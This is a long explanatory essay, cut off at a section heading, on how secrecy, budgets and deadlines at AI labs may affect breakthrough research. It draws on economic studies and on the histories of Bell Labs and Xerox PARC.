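# Restrictions on publication at large AI labs and their effect on breakthrough research

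## How publication rules, budgets and deadlines could affect exploratory research

Private companies do much of the leading research in artificial intelligence (AI), and for about a decade they published a large part of it. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how technology firms drew academics out of universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of that arrangement. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the race to sell AI products sped up. Leading firms began telling staff to keep results secret, and some told them to stop publishing altogether. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held some papers back for up to six months, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. *AI labs sought control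 over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over what outside testers of their models could publish.

Critics of the change worry most about exploratory research, in which nobody can say in advance what the answer will be, what use it will have or when the work will end. Product research, by contrast, aims to improve a specific product or model by a set date.

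### Three causes that usually arrive together

A publication restriction is any rule or practice by which a lab delays, edits or blocks its staff's publications. It mostly affects people outside the lab, who lose the chance to build on the results.

Inside a lab, the allocation of people and computing power limits which ideas researchers can test, even if the lab would let them publish freely. Deadlines affect which questions they choose. A researcher whose manager will judge her work in six months has good reason to avoid a problem that might take four years or might have no solution. Economists have studied the effect of deadlines in other settings. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) cites work by Manso and by Ederer and Manso on how rewarding long-run success while tolerating early failure encourages exploration. It also cites a study by Tian and Wang of young firms backed by venture capital,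 which found that firms whose investors tolerated failure more were more innovative, especially where the risk of failure was high. This is a correlation, and tolerant investors may simply pick more inventive firms.

A lab under competitive pressure tends to restrict publication, move chips to its flagship model and shorten deadlines at about the same time, so it is easy to mistake the effects of its budget for the effects of secrecy. Albergotti's account of reduced instruction-set computing (RISC), a way of designing processors, helps separate the two. IBM conceived RISC in 1975, saw no business purpose in it and set it aside. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley found out about the idea and spent years developing it with government money. RISC-based processors now run in practically every smartphone. IBM's allocation of resources stopped the work at IBM, but others could continue it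 because they knew of the idea. If IBM had also kept the idea completely secret, nobody elsewhere could have worked on it until someone thought of it again. Secrecy therefore does the most harm where a firm has also stopped funding the work.

### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Published research produces spillovers, which are benefits to others who did not pay for it, so on the simplest economic view a company should publish nothing. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) pointed out that firms tend to limit publication for this reason and were cutting their public research overall, so companies' growing presence at AI conferences went against the trend.

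Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022), in *Why do firms publish?*, reviewed 164 studies to find out what companies gain by publishing. Recruitment is one of the benefits cited most often. Researchers want a public record that they can take to their next job, and many will accept less money to have one. Stern studied postdoctoral biologists looking for work and found that the more science-minded employers offered lower wages. Sauermann and Roach found that firms that forbid publication are likely to pay extra, and that the extra is larger for people who trained at highly ranked institutions or think themselves especially gifted.

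Publishing also helps a firm learn what others know. Academics share data and unfinished findings with people they expect to reciprocate, and may shut out those who never do. Outsiders sometimes work on a problem a firm has published, at their own expense. Peer reviewers catch errors, and acceptance by a journal gives readers who cannot judge the work themselves a reason to trust it. A little-known company may publish just to get noticed. An employee of the Thai firm SCB 10X, interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), said that with only an internal model "no one will know how good your model is".

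Several of these benefits shrink as a lab becomes richer and better known. OpenAI hardly needs a conference paper to show that it is competent, and it can afford the higher wages.

AI companies have more to lose by publishing as their market becomes more valuable. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, the researcher Nur Ahmed told the journalist 许 (2026) that drug companies can publish a finding and still hold a patent on it, but AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance. In the same article, the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla called the Transformer paper a cautionary tale because Google patented parts of the technology, yet nobody pays Google for it.

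Apart from fear of rivals, labs may hold back research because it makes their products look bad or because it could be dangerous. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the lab had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of research on how models withstand deliberate attack, some of which could teach attackers how to defeat the defences.

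Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab is withholding research for safety or commercial reasons, because withholding it can serve both. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* lists ways a lab could profit from keeping even its safety methods secret. Customers would pay for "the only safe lab", and the lab would have a head start in complying when regulation tightened.

### Two mechanisms that pull in opposite directions

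Publishing a new result speeds up follow-on research, the later work that builds on that result, by putting more people on it. Other groups have different skills, data and hunches, so they try different ways of extending the result. If one of them finds the next step and publishes it, the original lab can use it too.

One argument for secrecy is that it gives a lab more reason to fund expensive, uncertain projects. If rivals can copy the result, they will take part of the profit from later work that builds on it, and the project may no longer be worth funding.

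*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025) models how sharing discoveries reduces each player's incentive to search but gives each player more discoveries to exploit. Each of *n* players chooses how much effort to spend on research. A discovery earns R_r, exploiting it afterwards earns R_a, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. When only the finder may exploit a discovery, a player searches until the cost of one more unit reaches (R_r + R_a)/2. When everyone may exploit it, the player stops at R_r + R_a/n², because most of the later profit from its own discovery goes to others. In the paper's laboratory game, there are four players and the expected rewards are 16 for R_r and about 26.6 for R_a, so the stopping points are about 21.3 without sharing and 17.7 with it. If costs rise with the square of effort, sharing makes each player search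 about 17% less, but the four players' combined discoveries, which each can now use, come to more than three times what a player would have had alone.

Contrary to the model's prediction, real players put in *more* effort overall when nobody had exclusive rights. They searched for hidden treasures on a grid of hexagons, where the first treasure in a cluster was worth 320 points and the two beside it 80 each. Lampert and colleagues attribute the result to a familiar tendency to give too little weight to rare events, which means that a bigger prize for an unlikely discovery hardly motivates people. It is unclear whether boards of directors share this bias, since they have forecasts to consult.

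Secrecy also has a drawback that exclusive rights of this kind do not. In the game, everyone saw that a treasure had been found, but when a lab hides a result, its rivals may spend a year rediscovering it.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that in programming contests on very hard computational problems, periods in which entrants could see the best solution so far produced about 2.3 times as many new records as closed periods of the same length. In closed data-science contests, the current record holder kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate while everyone else's rate fell steeply. A leading lab may therefore benefit from withholding its results even as the field slows down. However, the contests don't test whether closure helps labs fund expensive research, because entrants did not have to raise large sums before starting.

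### How much many groups help

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group working on a problem has a 2% chance of finding the next step in a given year, independent of the other groups. If only the original lab knows the starting result, the chance that somebody finds the next step that year is 2%. If fifty groups know it, the chance that they all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The average wait for the next step falls from fifty years to about a year and a half.

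This estimate depends almost entirely on the doubtful assumption that the groups succeed or fail independently. Groups that read the same papers may well try the same things. If the fifty groups pursue only ten distinct approaches, and groups with the same approach succeed or fail together, the yearly chance of a success is about 18%. With five approaches it is under 10%.

Sharing can cause researchers to crowd into the same approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest in which 733 people worked on an algorithm for computational biology. Some groups saw each other's partial solutions immediately, and others saw nothing until the end. In this contest, immediate sharing produced better solutions at lower cost, but participants tried fewer approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from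 the quality result, which comes from a single artificial setting. The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, concludes that early sharing probably suits problems with a known workable solution, and that waiting until the work is finished may be better where none exists yet. Exploratory research mostly deals with problems that have no known workable solution.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman reported a related result from computer simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In some settings, simulated scientists who knew less of each other's results were more reliable as a group, though slower. This is weak support for secrecy, because Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the benefit appears only for some values of the model's parameters.

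AI tools may add to the crowding if many groups take their ideas from similar models. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas from AI systems with the papers that human researchers later wrote. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that marked a field's frontier in the following year, while the human papers covered 36.5%.

None of this justifies withholding finished results. Boudreau and Lakhani found that sharing work in progress narrowed the range of approaches people tried, and a lab can keep its drafts private while publishing its papers. Some such privacy may even help exploration. In the model in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, confidentiality keeps an experiment that managers tried and rejected from being held against them later.

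The funding argument is more serious, because fifty groups can take the next step only if somebody has paid for the one before. Suppose the lab in the invented example would certainly fund the original project if it could keep the result secret, but might not if it had to publish. With fifty independent groups waiting, openness is still better if the lab has more than about a 3% chance of funding the project when it must publish. With only five distinct approaches, that chance must be above about 21%. Whether secrecy or openness is better therefore depends on how varied the outsiders' attempts would be and how many projects a lab would abandon if it could not hide the results, both of which are hard to observe.

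### What a six-month embargo adds up to

An embargo is a fixed delay between the completion of a piece of research and permission to publish it. Research results often depend on earlier ones, so these delays can accumulate. In a chain of ten results, if each group had to wait out a six-month embargo on the previous result before starting, the embargoes would delay completion of the tenth by four and a half years.

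| Work needed for each result | Ten results, no embargo | Ten results, six-month embargo | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 34.5 years | 15% |
| 1 year | 10 years | 14.5 years | 45% |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 7 years | 180% |

The same embargo does far more harm in a fast field than in a slow one. The table shows the worst case, since it assumes that every result in the chain comes from a lab with an embargo. If only one in five does, the ten-step chain loses about eleven months on average. The lab that imposes the embargo can also build on its own results without waiting. Ideas also leak when people change jobs, although DeepMind's noncompete terms slow this by keeping some staff from joining rivals for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

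Other sciences have long had delays of this size. The review *The academic impact of Open Science* reports a median of about five and a half months between the posting of a biology preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and its appearance in a journal. A six-month embargo therefore delays readers by about as much time as preprints save them in biology. *Plan U*, a proposal to make preprints compulsory for publicly funded science, cites a rough estimate that such savings could make discovery five times faster over ten years. That estimate looks high because, by the arithmetic above, a fivefold gain requires the wait to be four times as long as the work. With a six-month embargo, each result would have to take only about six weeks to produce.

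### What counts as release

Different kinds of publication help other researchers to different degrees. A traditional research paper describes a method and the experiments behind it in enough detail for specialists to try it themselves. A technical report may look similar but give only test scores, with little about the model's design, data or training. Other researchers benefit from learning that a result is possible, but they don't learn how to achieve it.

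When a lab releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that determine the trained model's behaviour. Outsiders can then run the model, adapt it and study its internal workings, but they can't tell from the weights how the lab produced them or what it tried without success. Released code shows the exact procedure, but outsiders may be unable to repeat it without the data and computing power. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it "open-washing" when firms release code and weights, withhold the training data or the means of evaluation, and take credit for transparency.

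Counts of papers miss much of the research that AI companies release. 许 reports on a study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford, which found that more than half of 317 AI companies valued at over a billion dollars had never taken a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint. But the study did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because peer review can take months or years. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued in response that the venue matters little compared with whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it. The venue can be very informal. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a tweet in July 2026 to announce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding open problem.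 Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

### Why recent breakthroughs are hard to judge

A breakthrough here means a result that opens a line of work many others then follow. The only real test is what people build on the result, which takes years, so an obscure paper may turn out to be a breakthrough and the solution to a famous problem may not. For example, an observer in 1976 would have had no reason to think that IBM's shelved processor design mattered.

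Secrecy delays and distorts any test of whether publication restrictions reduce breakthroughs. Researchers usually measure influence by citations, and *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) used such measures and found that corporate AI papers had consistently had more impact than academic ones over the previous decade. But nobody can cite a method that a company keeps secret. If labs stopped publishing their discoveries, the number of visible breakthroughs would fall even if they kept making discoveries at the same rate.

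A period with few breakthroughs is also weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Yin and Wang tracked records across 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, from superconductors and protein structures to AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. In every field, new records came in bursts separated by long lulls, and the longer a lull had lasted, the longer it was likely to continue. Most of these records were small refinements of the previous best, so they are only a rough proxy for breakthroughs. But if breakthroughs follow a similar pattern, a few years with few of them after 2023 could have occurred even if no lab had changed its policy.

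## Bell Labs: long research paid for by a telephone monopoly

The great years of Bell Laboratories are far enough in the past that we can tell which of its results were breakthroughs. Bell Labs was the research arm of the Bell System, the group of companies through which American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) ran most US telephone service. Its scientists invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) counts nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards for work done there.

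The history of Bell Labs also helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of money. In 1956 the US government opened Bell's patents to almost everyone but barely changed the laboratory's funding. In 1984 it broke up the telephone monopoly that paid for the research.

### Where the money came from

AT&T owned local operating companies, which provided telephone service, and Western Electric, which made the equipment. The operating companies paid a licence fee that supported Bell Labs, founded in 1925. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) describes the fee as a tax, approved by state regulators, on the service revenues of most of these companies. According to *Western Electric*, a survey of the company and the Bell System, local companies that merged took over the earlier licence contracts behind the fee, in most cases with little change.

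Regulation made this money unusually safe. Under rate-of-return regulation, a monopoly may charge enough to cover its approved costs plus a fixed return on the capital it has invested:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × invested capital)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owners have invested $1 billion and the regulator allows them a 7% return, or $70 million a year. If the company spends another $10 million on research and the regulator accepts the expense, telephone bills rise by $10 million in total and the owners still earn $70 million. A company in a competitive market can't raise its price just because its research costs more, so the $10 million comes out of its profit. Regulators could refuse an expense, and rates took time to adjust, but a Bell project that failed after eight years cost the shareholders little.

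The fee also grew with the telephone business, whether or not the laboratory had produced anything useful lately. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, give these figures:

| Year | Operating revenue | Staff of Bell Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $3.2 billion | 6,000 |
| 1955 | $5.3 billion | 10,000 |
| 1960 | $7.3 billion | 12,000 |
| 1965 | $11 billion | 15,000 |

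Managers who could expect this kind of growth did not need to show results before the next budget. AT&T also expected to be running the same network decades later, so it could wait for research to pay off.

The drawback of the formula is that it offers little reward for success, as well as little penalty for failure. The National Research Council notes that the monopoly was under little pressure to improve its services quickly, and that it adopted several of its own laboratory's inventions slowly or not at all.

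Most Bell Labs staff didn't do exploratory research. According to the National Research Council, the Bell companies had about 1,000 researchers in 1960, when Bell Labs employed 12,000 people. Much of the other work was development for Western Electric and the telephone companies. Bell Labs also did military work, taking on about a thousand projects during the Second World War and later running Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

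### A practical mission with freedom in method

The telephone network gave Bell's researchers hard problems. A coast-to-coast line, for example, needed amplifiers because the signal faded over 3,000 miles of cable. Developing a vacuum-tube amplifier took years of fundamental research from the 1910s on, and the researchers worked closely with the engineers who had to install the tubes.

When AT&T founded Bell Labs, nobody knew which sciences would help with such problems, so the company paid for many of them. Harold Arnold, its first head of research, listed fields from metallurgy and magnetism to physiology, psychology and meteorology. This was reasonable for a company that made everything from components to complete networks, because an unexpected finding had a good chance of being useful somewhere in the business. It also left many results unused. A federal investigation in 1934 found that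 Bell was using 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

Bell Labs also kept some of its work secret. In 1934 Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine there. AT&T's managers hid it and neither patented nor sold it, because they thought customers who feared being recorded would make fewer calls. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) lists it among several inventions that the monopoly held back from the public. Bell Labs had plenty of money and time in this case, and only a restriction on publication kept the invention from others.

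### The transistor: six months of silence and four years to a full account

The transistor came out of a directed programme. The telephone network amplified signals with vacuum tubes, which were bulky and burned out, and switched calls with mechanical relays, which were slow. Mervin Kelly, who ran research at Bell Labs, wanted an electronic device to replace both. In 1945 the laboratory set up a group to study the physics of solids under the physicist William Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan. The group chose its own materials and experiments, although its purpose was practical.

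Shockley's first amplifier design was meant to use an electric field to control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor, a material that conducts better than an insulator but worse than a metal. It failed because the field had almost no effect. John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the inside from the field. He and the experimenter Walter Brattain stopped trying to build the amplifier and studied surfaces. In December 1947 this work led them to a different device, two metal contacts set close together on a piece of germanium, which amplified a signal. They demonstrated it to Bell's managers on December 23. A manager who had judged the group in 1946 by whether Shockley's amplifier worked could have closed it down.

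Bell then kept the invention secret for about six months while its staff studied it and prepared patent applications. The company filed them in June 1948 and announced the transistor on July 1, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). Bardeen and Brattain published a short description in *Physical Review* that month.

This six-month silence lasted about as long as the longest delays reported at Google DeepMind. It probably did less harm than an equal delay would do in AI today, because the next steps with the transistor took years. But companies with no ties to Bell waited more than four years after the invention for proper instruction in making transistors. The main patents came out in 1950 and 1951. In September 1951 Bell held a first meeting, for engineers working on military equipment. In April 1952 more than 100 people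 from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium, where Bell's staff taught them manufacturing methods, including much practical know-how that was not in any patent. More than 30 companies then took a licence, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties.

Bell had mixed reasons for teaching possible competitors. The government had sued in 1949 to break up AT&T, and the company's managers didn't want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices for transistor licences. Some engineers also expected to learn from the licensees. Jack Morton, who worked on vacuum tubes at Bell, argued for licensing for this reason, and internal memos written a decade later contain the same hope that engineers elsewhere would make the transistor cheaper and more reliable.

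Outsiders built on Bell's transistor work. Masaru Ibuka took a licence in 1953 for Sony, then a small company struggling to survive, and by 1957 Sony had released a pocket radio that sold over 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on Bell's course. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal, a Bell scientist, to mass-produce transistors.

To measure the effect of the licences, Nagler and colleagues counted the patents that cited Bell's transistor patents. A patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on research. They matched 72 transistor patents with patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. From 1953 the transistor patents received about 130% more citations a year than the matched patents did on average.

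An invention as important as the transistor is hard to match fairly. The most cited patent in the comparison group covered a television apparatus, a much narrower invention. Nagler and colleagues therefore also compared citations to the same transistor patents from different fields. They found that citations increased outside telecommunications but not within it, where Bell still controlled the market.

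People who had not attended the symposia accounted for most of the additional citations, although attendees increased theirs more relative to their usual patenting. When royalties later fell to zero, citations did not rise further, so getting a licence at all seems to have mattered more than its price. Because the symposia and the licence came together, the data can't fully separate their effects. Some of the later inventions might also have appeared anyway, a few years later.

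### What happened when Bell's patents became free

The 1949 lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The government had wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against this, and the Attorney General invited AT&T to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T proposed licensing its patents.

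The final decree barred Bell from every business except telecommunications and made it license all its existing patents free of charge to almost any applicant. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on patents issued later. In early 1955, before the decree took effect, Bell began to slow its pending applications at the patent office, apparently so that more of the patents would be issued after the cut-off date and could earn royalties.

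Economists treat the decree as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some cases but not for similar ones, which lets them estimate its effect. Watzinger and colleagues took Bell patents published before the lawsuit began, so nobody could have chosen them with the decree in mind. They matched 4,533 of these to 70,180 control patents from other companies with the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. Other companies cited the two groups at about the same rate from 1949 to 1954, then cited the Bell patents more often until around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

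The calculation compares how much each group's citations changed. Without the decree, each Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. It received about 0.020 more, an increase of 17%. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the total is about 940 extra citations over the six years.

Newcomers accounted for most of the increase. Watzinger and colleagues call an inventor or company young and small if its first patent came less than ten years before it cited Bell and it had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations from this group rose by 32%, while citations from everyone else rose by about 6%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net price. Companies that offered their own patents in exchange got lower rates, but new companies had few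 to offer.

General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and International Telephone and Telegraph already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new. They did not start citing the Bell patents more, so a general boom in electronics probably does not explain the rise. People with no connection to Bell cited the patents more after the decree, while former Bell inventors and their collaborators cited them less, so the increase did not come from scientists who had left Bell and taken their knowledge with them.

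The 17% comes from the 2017 working paper. In the journal version, which has the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Nagler and colleagues later repeated the analysis without the transistor patents, and their rounded figures imply an increase of about 18%, so the result doesn't depend on those patents.

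The working paper also reports that total patenting grew about 25% more in narrow technology classes that contained a freed Bell patent than in similar classes without one. This is less convincing evidence of the decree's effect, because the difference began to appear in 1953, before anyone knew the decree's terms. The transistor licences of 1952 may explain part of it.

### Why nothing changed inside telecommunications

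The government had sued to help rival makers of telephone equipment, but Watzinger and colleagues found no detectable benefit to them. About 42% of the freed patents were most likely to be used in that industry, yet almost all the additional citations came from other fields, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles.

Rivals could now use Bell's designs but still had almost no customers. The operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that a right to manufacture was rather useless without a market. Outside telecommunications, newcomers could use Bell's inventions without competing with Bell for customers, because the decree kept Bell out of those markets.

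This matters for the funding argument that a company will pay for less research if it must share the results. Bell cited its own patents a little less after the decree, but the increase in citations by others was more than three times as large as that drop. The laboratory kept growing, and AT&T's reported research spending stayed at about 0.5% of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, although those accounts may leave out parts of the Bell System. The laboratory's work shifted towards telecommunications, the only business AT&T could now enter.

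Telephone customers went on paying for Bell Labs whatever happened to the patents. The company lost exclusive use of its inventions mainly in markets where it couldn't sell anything, and it could still charge for new ones. A firm that finances research from the profits of earlier discoveries is in a much weaker position. The Bell case is therefore little evidence that such a firm, or companies in general, would keep funding research after losing control of the results.

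The study also measures the effect of licensing rather than publication. Anyone could read Bell's patents before 1956, and the decree changed only who could use them and at what price. When an AI lab withholds a method, outsiders don't know what it is, so a free licence wouldn't help them. Removing a legal barrier increased citations by 17%, but that figure doesn't measure how much follow-on research a lab prevents by keeping a method secret.

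### The break-up and the retreat from science

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, for much the same conduct, and this time it won a separation. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the split took effect on January 1, 1984. American Heritage's *Breaking Connection* puts the assets of the 22 local companies at about $115 billion, three quarters of the Bell System's total. The local companies became seven regional ones. Shortly before the split, Bell Labs had 25,000 employees at 20 sites, according to American Heritage's *Bell Labs* (2025).

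The local companies stopped paying the licence fee and set up their own research consortium, Bellcore. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs and still funded it from telephone revenue, but now had to compete with MCI and Sprint for long-distance customers. According to the National Research Council, Bell Labs began reducing its long-term, fundamental research at this point because of falling prices, the prospect of lower revenue and the need to compete.

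Patent records are more encouraging. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. From 1982 to 1990, patenting by US inventors grew 19% more in the Bell technologies, an additional 1,065 patents a year, and inventors tried a wider range of technical approaches. Equipment makers could now sell to the local telephone companies, which Western Electric had supplied almost exclusively. Firms that already held patents produced about 63% of the increase.

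Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how Bell itself would have fared without the break-up by building an artificial comparison company, a weighted mix of firms whose patent counts had moved like Bell's before the break-up. The mix was 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. Compared with it, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24%. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by citations, a rise of 37%, when compared with a second mix chosen to match Bell's most cited patents.

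How can both accounts be right? One reason is that they measure different things. A patent records a useful invention, and much fundamental research never produces one. The patent study also stops in 1990, when many scientists whom Bell Labs had hired under the old system were still working there. Neither the number of researchers nor the budget collapsed at first:

| Year | Researchers in Bell companies and their successors | Research and development spending |
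|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 1,000 | |
| 1981 | 1,200 | $3.2 billion |
| 1997 | about 1,920 | |
| 2001 | 1,570 | $6 billion |

The National Research Council took these figures from Michael Noll. They show that staff and budget counts can miss the change that people at the laboratories complained about, since research can move from ten-year questions to two-year ones while the budget grows. AT&T split itself up again at the end of 1995. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, a new equipment maker, and about a quarter of the research staff went to AT&T Labs, which worked on problems suited to a service company.

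Secrecy may have increased too. In September 1983, before the break-up, the trade magazine Communications News explained in *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much* that the 1956 decree had kept the Bell System from fully exploiting many of the laboratory's inventions. The break-up freed AT&T from those restrictions and exposed it to competition at the same time.

Other large companies also retreated from science, so the break-up can't fully explain Bell's retreat. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) studied large corporations between 1980 and 2007 using data on about 312,000 company papers, along with patents and stock market values. Company scientists in a range of industries published less over time. Investors also came to value a firm's scientific research less, while the value they placed on its patents stayed steady.

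*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018), the journal version of earlier work by Arora and colleagues, upheld their conclusion that greater secrecy was unlikely to be the main reason firms published less. It also found no sign that science had become less useful for invention. Firms' retreat from science was associated with globalisation and with a focus on fewer lines of business. These associations don't prove what caused the decline, but the second fits Bell closely. Bell made components, built networks and sold telephone calls, so it could use unexpected discoveries in almost any field, while each successor left after two break-ups could use fewer of them.

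The firms in this larger group seem to have changed mainly what they funded, rather than what they let their scientists publish.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

The old Bell Labs depended on profits that regulation protected, and no AI lab has that protection. Google is probably the closest case, since its search advertising long produced far more money than its research cost. Watzinger and Schnitzer calculate that the Bell System's revenue in 1974 equalled 1.7% of US economic output, against 0.9% for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2020. But no regulator guaranteed Google a return, and a rival product could threaten its income within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic are even less protected, because they sell the technology they are researching. A large research budget at one of these companies doesn't mean it can be as patient as AT&T could.

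Bell also had to provide telephone service widely, at prices that regulators controlled, and it spent much of the period under an antitrust lawsuit or a decree. It licensed the transistor, its best-known act of openness, during one of those lawsuits. The law rarely requires AI labs to share a valuable method with competitors, so they can usually decide for themselves whether to do so.

Bell shared its technology most freely in markets where it could not compete. Its patents helped companies that made radios and instruments, markets Bell was not allowed to enter. In its own business, telecommunications, it kept rivals away from its customers for decades. An AI lab that publishes a better way to train models helps companies that sell models to the same customers, so its position is closer to Bell's in the telephone business. If Bell had had to compete with Sony to sell radios, it might have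 been slower to offer the course.

The cost of entry is the hardest part of the comparison to settle. A transistor licence cost about $245,000 in today's money and let a small company start making a product. Training a frontier model costs many times more. If a published method is useful only at that scale, newcomers like those that responded most strongly in 1956 can do little with it. But a university group or a start-up can test many AI methods on small models, and can adapt a large open-weight model without paying to train one. For that kind of research, following up a published idea may cost less now than it did for the companies that sent engineers to Bell's 1952 symposium.

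## Xerox PARC: inventions that other companies turned into products

Unlike Bell, Xerox had no protected income. It paid for its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) with profits from photocopiers, and rivals were soon taking its copier customers. PARC opened in 1970, and within about five years its staff had built a personal computer with overlapping windows, an office network and a laser printer. Apple, Microsoft and others then made fortunes from PARC's ideas. In *Parc life*, Mathieson quotes Steve Jobs of Apple claiming in 1996 that Xerox could have owned the entire computer industry.

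Xerox earned money from PARC's research, mainly through the laser printer, although the popular story says it got nothing back. Other companies took most of the computer business that grew out of PARC.

### A computer laboratory far from the copier business

In 1969 Xerox bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars. Jack Goldman, who ran research at Xerox, told the company's head, Peter McColough, that a computer business needed a computer laboratory. McColough had promised investors that Xerox would develop "the architecture of information", a phrase that neither he nor his speechwriter had defined. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) reports that early employees gave widely different answers when asked what PARC was for. The vagueness helped them, because it made it hard to reject a project for not fitting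 the plan.

Most of the inside story comes from those interviews. Perry recalls in *Playing Woodward and Bernstein At Xerox Parc* that the former staff wanted the world to know what they had done, so their view of who was to blame is best treated with some caution.

Xerox could fund a vague plan because of its first great copier, the Model 914. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes how Kodak, General Electric and IBM all turned the machine down. It cost about $2,000 to make, when a typical office copier sold for $300. Xerox leased it for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each additional copy. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day, which comes to roughly $1,600 a month per machine, assuming 20 working days. At that rate, a machine earned back its manufacturing cost in under six weeks,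 before the cost of servicing it. By 1972 the company's revenue had grown from $30 million to $2.5 billion.

The copier managers worked in Rochester, New York, and Goldman put PARC across the country, near Stanford University. The distance kept the copier business from setting PARC's research agenda, but it also meant that few people with power at Xerox knew or cared what the researchers were doing. In 1975 Xerox shut down Scientific Data Systems, the division that might have sold PARC's computers.

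George Pake, a physicist, ran the centre and hired Robert Taylor to help recruit computer scientists. Taylor had directed the computing office of ARPA, the US military's research agency, and had funded many of the field's best people. Nine of the first staff came from a small company, Berkeley Computer Corporation. According to Mathieson, a recession also helped recruiting because other employers were laying people off.

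Managers did not assign projects. A researcher with an idea had to talk colleagues into working on it, which the staff called "Tom Sawyering", after the Mark Twain character who gets his friends to whitewash a fence for him. Taylor's group presented new ideas to each other in a room furnished with beanbags. The Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* describes the response as frank and sometimes brutal. Colleagues did much of the weeding out of weak ideas at PARC, with no product deadline in mind.

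The founders also vowed never to build a system that 100 people couldn't use, which was expensive. The group built its first computer as a copy of a machine from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a rival of Scientific Data Systems, because Xerox did not want to be seen buying the original. Some colleagues thought that building machines wasn't research at all. James Mitchell, one of the recruits from Berkeley, replied that you can't tell whether a system's ideas are any good without building it. Daily use could also end a project. Another PARC group spent years on Polos, a system that split office tasks among a cluster of machines, but the centre dropped it when it became clear that everyone was using the Alto instead.

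### The Alto, its windows and the network

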